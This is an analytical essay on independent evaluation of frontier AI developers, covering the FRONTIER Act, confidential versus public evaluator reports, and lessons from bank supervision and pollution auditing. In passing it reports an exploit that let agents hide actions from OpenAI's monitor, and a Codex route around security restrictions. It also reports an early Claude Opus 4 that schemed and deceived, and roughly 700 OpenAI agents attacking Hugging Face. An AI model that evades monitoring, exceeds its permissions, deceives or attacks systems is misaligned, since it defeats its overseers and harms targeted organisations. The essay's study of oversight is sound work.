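In October, the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models. The statement isn't law, though it sounds like it goes further than the Accord, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements.

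The FRONTIER Act would create binding requirements. The Commerce Department would license and oversee independent verification organisations, according to a section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). State attorneys general could also choose to receive incident reports and to enforce the law. The bill text from Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, gives annual revenue thresholds of $50 million for the main duties and $5 billion for very large developers.

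An earlier draft was stricter in some ways. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June version required audits every six months, with full access to company records, staff and systems. PolicyRisk describes the audits in the July bill as annual. Six months is already a long time in AI development, and a company could release several models between yearly audits.

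Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the larger package containing the bill might be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 18 November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

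The bill may now change considerably because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

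The rewrite also changes how the bill would affect the state laws in the table. Saxena reports, citing Trahan's office, that the original proposal would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. A Democratic Congress would then need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

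### A full report for officials and a summary for everyone else

A common proposal for resolving the conflict between secrecy and disclosure is to let an authority read everything and give the public a summary. The EU's Code comes closest to this. The FRONTIER Act puts a licensed verifier between the developer and the government, while California and New York give officials only parts of the evidence.

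This arrangement provides several safeguards that a voluntary report doesn't. Someone outside the developer reads the dangerous or commercially valuable parts, and the developer can't end the relationship if it dislikes that reader's opinion. The developer also has to put a detailed account on record when it releases the model, which investigators can compare with what the company knew if the model later causes harm. And a developer is less likely to publish a rosy summary if an official has the full version and can notice the difference.

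However, the authority has to be able to understand the reports it receives. UK AISI has said that the science of evaluation is not mature enough for outside tests to certify a system as safe, so officials can't just look for a pass mark. They need staff who can recognise weak elicitation or a badly chosen test, and such people are scarce and expensive. If a law required reports but didn't fund staff to assess them, the reports would mostly sit unused. The June draft of the American legislation addressed this by giving CAISI a legal basis and $300 million over three years.

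The authority also needs powers to deal with ordinary problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A filter that fails 12% of the time should worry officials but probably doesn't meet that description. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such gaps early. The EU's range of measures seems better in this respect, although the AI Office has been able to enforce them only since August 2026.

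Willingness to act is harder to write into law. An authority may ignore a bad report because it is understaffed or because its government wants a domestic company to win. It may also act too harshly against a company that has fallen out with the government. Since the report is confidential, the public may be unable to tell any of these from good judgement. Sending reports to several authorities would help, which is why the FRONTIER Act's provision for state attorneys general is useful. A governor's party may differ from the president's, and a state official can act when the federal government doesn't.

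Authorities could also publish more about their own work without revealing anyone's secrets. The AI Office could report each year how many model reports it received, how many it asked for more evidence about, how many models it tested itself and how many it required changes to. The public would at least know if the office had asked no questions about any of the reports. California's emergency office will have to do a modest version of this from 2027, by publishing anonymised summaries of the incident reports it receives.

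## Whether private or public reports hold developers to account

An evaluation holds a developer to account only if someone finds a fault and the finding reaches a person or organisation that can compel the developer to change or reward it for changing.

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model can switch off the software that monitors it. A private report reaches the people who can repair the fault fastest, and they will often want to. But if the repair would delay a profitable release, the managers who read the report would lose by acting on it, and nobody outside knows enough to push them. A public report can reach customers, investors, insurers, journalists, legislators and the developer's other employees. Most of them won't read it, and each has limited power. For instance, a customer can switch to another company's model but may not know whether it is safer.

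Secrecy can help evaluators find faults while making developers less likely to fix them. Suppose evaluators with private access find 80% of serious faults and the developer fixes half of those, or 40% of the total. If the evaluators published their findings, the developer might fix 80% of the faults they found, but become so guarded that they found only 50%. It would still fix 40% of the total. Which arrangement is better depends on how much developers hide from evaluators who publish, and on how much publicity pushes developers to fix faults.

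### What developers reveal in private

One argument for private reports is that developers show outsiders more when the findings will stay private, and can fix faults before attackers learn of them. A pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 supports this argument fairly well. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building.

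The two researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, after OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards.

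OpenAI would have been very unlikely to give this code to people who intended to publish everything, and describing the exploit before it was fixed would have been foolish. However, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's statement that the faults are gone. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed.

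Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor bases a public conclusion on private facts that the report doesn't state. He doesn't mean the term as an insult, and thinks the method is sometimes right. He also points out that an evaluator that wants to press companies to behave better should make them easy to compare, but that doing so gives them more to lose by sharing private information.

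METR used this method to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had access to staff and to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, with a lot of uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and that METR said the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

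Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern, and without the confidentiality the public probably wouldn't have this important estimate. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, and outsiders can't judge who was right without the evidence.

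It is also unclear what the finding obliges anyone to do. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to the policy. Anthropic wrote the threshold, judges whether it has crossed it and decides what to do next. METR has no power to overrule those decisions, though it can publicly disagree with them.

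### What bank examiners have that evaluators lack

Confidential reports can work well when the reader has the power to act on them. American supervisors rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six subjects, including its capital, management and liquidity, and federal rules forbid the bank to disclose the ratings. Confidentiality may make bankers franker, and news of a bad rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. Supervisors can get a response without publicity because they can demand records, fine the bank, restrict its business and remove its executives. They generally publish formal enforcement orders, so the public hears about many of the worst cases.

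Anthropic cites bank supervision in support of its arrangement with METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* summarises the company's argument that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to notice dangers to the public in time. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't publish all of its safety information, so it gives evaluators deep access and expects them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

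Anthropic admits that the parallel with bank examiners isn't perfect, since METR has no legal powers. But METR can publish its assessment without the company's permission, so it relies on publicity instead of the law. An evaluator with neither legal power nor the right to publish can only try to persuade the developer.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and METR has six people. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, though he still prefers the arrangement to nothing. Six people could investigate a narrow question well, but they can't supervise the whole company.

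Legal power isn't always enough, either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) concluded that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. Because the ratings were confidential, depositors couldn't see the bank's problems or the supervisors' slow response.

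### What happened to the companies named in a public audit

The best-known evidence that publication changes AI products comes from tests of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the researchers named the companies.

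*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same, August 2018 | Error for everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
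| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The improvements are much too large to be due to chance, and being named seems very likely to have contributed to them.

It's harder to say how much. The study covers only five companies, and it didn't choose at random which ones to name. The first audit didn't test Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have improved over the same period, from an even worse start. The named companies knew which test the researchers had used and could have tuned their products to similar photographs. The auditors had also told them about the results before publication, so the study can't separate the effect of a private warning from that of publicity.

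The fault was also unusually well suited to a public campaign. Anyone could test the products without an agreement, the error rates were easy to understand, and the companies could fix much of the problem with better training data. Publicity might be less effective when a model occasionally hides its intentions, because that fault is harder to demonstrate and nobody knows how to fix it reliably.

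### Whether an outside evaluation has changed a release

Apollo Research may have come closest to holding a developer to account when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. That version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company. Anthropic reported this advice in the model's system card that May. It released a later version and said it had fixed a bug in the one Apollo tested. But Anthropic would have kept training the model anyway, so Apollo may have confirmed a decision the company had already made.

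In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model, Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* quotes Kevin Hassett, a White House official, as saying that the company had agreed to wait "until our officials have figured everything out". He didn't mention any outside evaluator's findings.

Two months later the government forced a change by restricting foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GARP reports that Anthropic said it had to abruptly disable Fable 5. If the restrictions resulted from Amazon's report of a supposed jailbreak, a private warning to someone with power led to action within weeks. However, Amazon wasn't working as an evaluator, and the model was already on sale.

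There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a developer canceled or postponed a release because of an outside evaluator's finding, though confidentiality may have hidden some. Repairs, such as OpenAI's patches to its monitoring system, are easier to find. They matter too, but fixing a problem that a developer acknowledges doesn't show how it would respond to a finding it disputes.

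### Why an evaluator may hold back

Developers usually decide who evaluates them, what the evaluator sees and sometimes what it earns. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Even an honest evaluator may respond to this by giving the developer the benefit of the doubt when it isn't sure whether a finding is serious.

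The most familiar problem is financial conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. According to the paper, the firm ignored signs of fraud.

METR avoids this by taking no payment from developers, and it can increasingly afford to. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). But it has other ties to AI companies. According to NPR, METR disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with employees of the companies. Such ties are probably hard to avoid in a field with a few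 dozen organisations worldwide.

Accenture's conflict would be easier to avoid. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying for the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture also have a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The group promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. In their open letter, the evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Neither company acknowledged the possible conflict in its press release.

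A month later, Anthropic listed financial and operational independence among its own conditions for evaluators. Accenture doesn't seem to meet them. It is, however, big enough to survive losing one client, while a small evaluator might not be. But Accenture also profits if businesses trust Claude, so a damning report could cost it more than its evaluation fee.

A developer may also want to buy its evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour.

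Some evidence suggests that evaluators can criticize a developer without losing access. METR (2026) concluded in its May review that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's own conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. It also said Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration in AI research. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access to study that acceleration. One case doesn't prove much, especially since the discussions had begun earlier in the year, but it counts against the view that any criticism ends the relationship.

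### What METR and Redwood could see after the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows these pressures in the most detail. METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which had asked for one of them. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July 2026. According to METR, the agreement excluded how training had produced the agents' behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. It also excluded the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

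On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They did not get a second set, of 1,196 transcripts, until their third visit in mid-August. It came from a broader search for agents that had used an unsanctioned message board. The two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The extra visits led to substantial changes in the report. For example, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

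They had no direct access to OpenAI's data and had to ask for what they wanted, though OpenAI agreed to several requests and nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth. They also could not run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that independent investigators should be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce its behaviour.

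The three investigators couldn't read nearly all of the material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them but couldn't rule this out, and it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, later wrote that its output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

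The investigators' private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to the public version, nothing else important to the conclusions is missing, except where noted.

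The investigators say in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. Few evaluators are this open, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI, since it describes about 700 of the developer's agents attacking another company. But readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher if the investigators hadn't been worried about future access.

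OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. METR and Redwood didn't see the report before publication or check its claims. The investigation may have contributed to Altman's September promise of more access for evaluators, but the attack, a rival's similar promise and a lot of bad press may have contributed too.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

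OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's team. In posts reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he writes that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual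 property.

OpenAI disputes this account in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the "significant breach of trust" went beyond what their open letter described. It also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and that it doesn't normally discuss individual cases. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

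The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and the researchers say it hasn't told them either. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may enforce a rule more strictly against employees it finds troublesome.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals weaken the argument that private evaluations bring out more candour, because they do so only if employees feel safe talking to the evaluator. Balesni says his former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that OpenAI will search their personal phones. Written rules about what staff may tell an assessor would help, and would also protect OpenAI's secrets. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI hasn't pulled back entirely, since METR was among the four assessors it announced in November, though with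 a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

### When Gujarat stopped letting factories choose their auditors

Some of the best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from Gujarat, India. Certain factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half stayed in the ordinary system. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

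Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys. The engineers' measurements showed the real figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which would move a typical factory from the median to roughly the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

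The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much each one contributed. The auditors also had an easier job than AI evaluators. Engineers can repeat a chimney reading, but two evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer.

The auditors' reports went to the regulator and weren't meant for the public. The Gujarat case therefore supports the view that confidential reports can change behaviour if the evaluator is independent and the reader can punish a bad result, in this case by closing the factory. An honest private report sent only to the developer is independent but carries no threat of punishment.

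### Applying this to AI

Koivula and Tlaie propose a central fund for AI that would both select and pay assessors. Leading developers might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million a year at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Each developer would get new assessors after a set period, and assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

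A fund would deal with payment, but METR already takes no payment and still worries about access. Developers would also have to agree in advance to admit any qualified evaluator the fund picked and give it a minimum level of access. Otherwise, a developer could let the fund pay for friendly evaluators and find security reasons to refuse the others.

Random assignment would be harder than it was in Gujarat, because few organisations can test for biological risks or study a model's internals. The fund could still choose at random among the qualified ones in each field. With only two or three candidates, the choice wouldn't be very unpredictable, but the developer couldn't pick the most lenient one.

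Repeat checks seem the easiest part to copy. A second team could reanalyse a sample of the evidence behind a private report and say whether it reached the same conclusion. This would be especially useful for METR's study of Anthropic, because the public can't see most of the key evidence. The developer would have to preserve the models and logs, and a few more people would learn its secrets.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that developers should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports, and that governments and industry should set standards and make sure evaluators have money and access. A published review would be better than a private report, but the developer would apparently still choose the reviewer. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports government licensing of evaluators, told CNBC that evaluators who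 depend on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

Brundage, of AVERI, and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what the evaluator can see.

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
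- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

An assurance level could make a private audit more useful to outsiders by showing roughly how much the auditor had taken on trust. But a developer could still ignore a bad result from an AAL-2 audit, so the paper also suggests ways to reward good audits and punish bad auditors. Governments could require audits before buying AI for areas such as health and defence, and insurers could ask for them too. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire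 automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, so that a developer can't keep advertising an outdated result.

### Whether evaluations give developers unearned credibility

Some people who want to stop the race to build more powerful AI think that outside evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that testing for dangerous abilities is of little use unless something prevents the developer from releasing a model that fails. Without such a rule, the developer can say that independent experts have examined its model, and the public hears no warning and assumes the model is safe. They also say that testing shifts the burden of proof to outsiders, who have to show that a model is dangerous, when the developer ought to show that it is safe. Finally, they argue that evaluation work attracts money and talented people that might otherwise go to campaigns for laws.

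Evaluators accept part of this. METR has tried to dispel the idea that it oversees the leading companies and would warn everyone if it saw something alarming, and UK AISI doesn't claim to certify models as safe. But evaluators also argue that any future law will need people who know how to test models, and that people can't learn this without access to real models. A legislature can make testing compulsory much faster if competent testers already exist. Evaluators' findings also give campaigners evidence. People who want a slowdown can use METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which nobody could have produced from public data alone.

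The reply is convincing about the value of the work but less so about how companies use it. A careful disclaimer on METR's website doesn't help someone who reads only that external testing was "consistent with" the developer's conclusions. Evaluators could reduce the problem by letting a developer cite their work only if the developer also states what they didn't check, and by reserving the right to correct the developer publicly if it doesn't.
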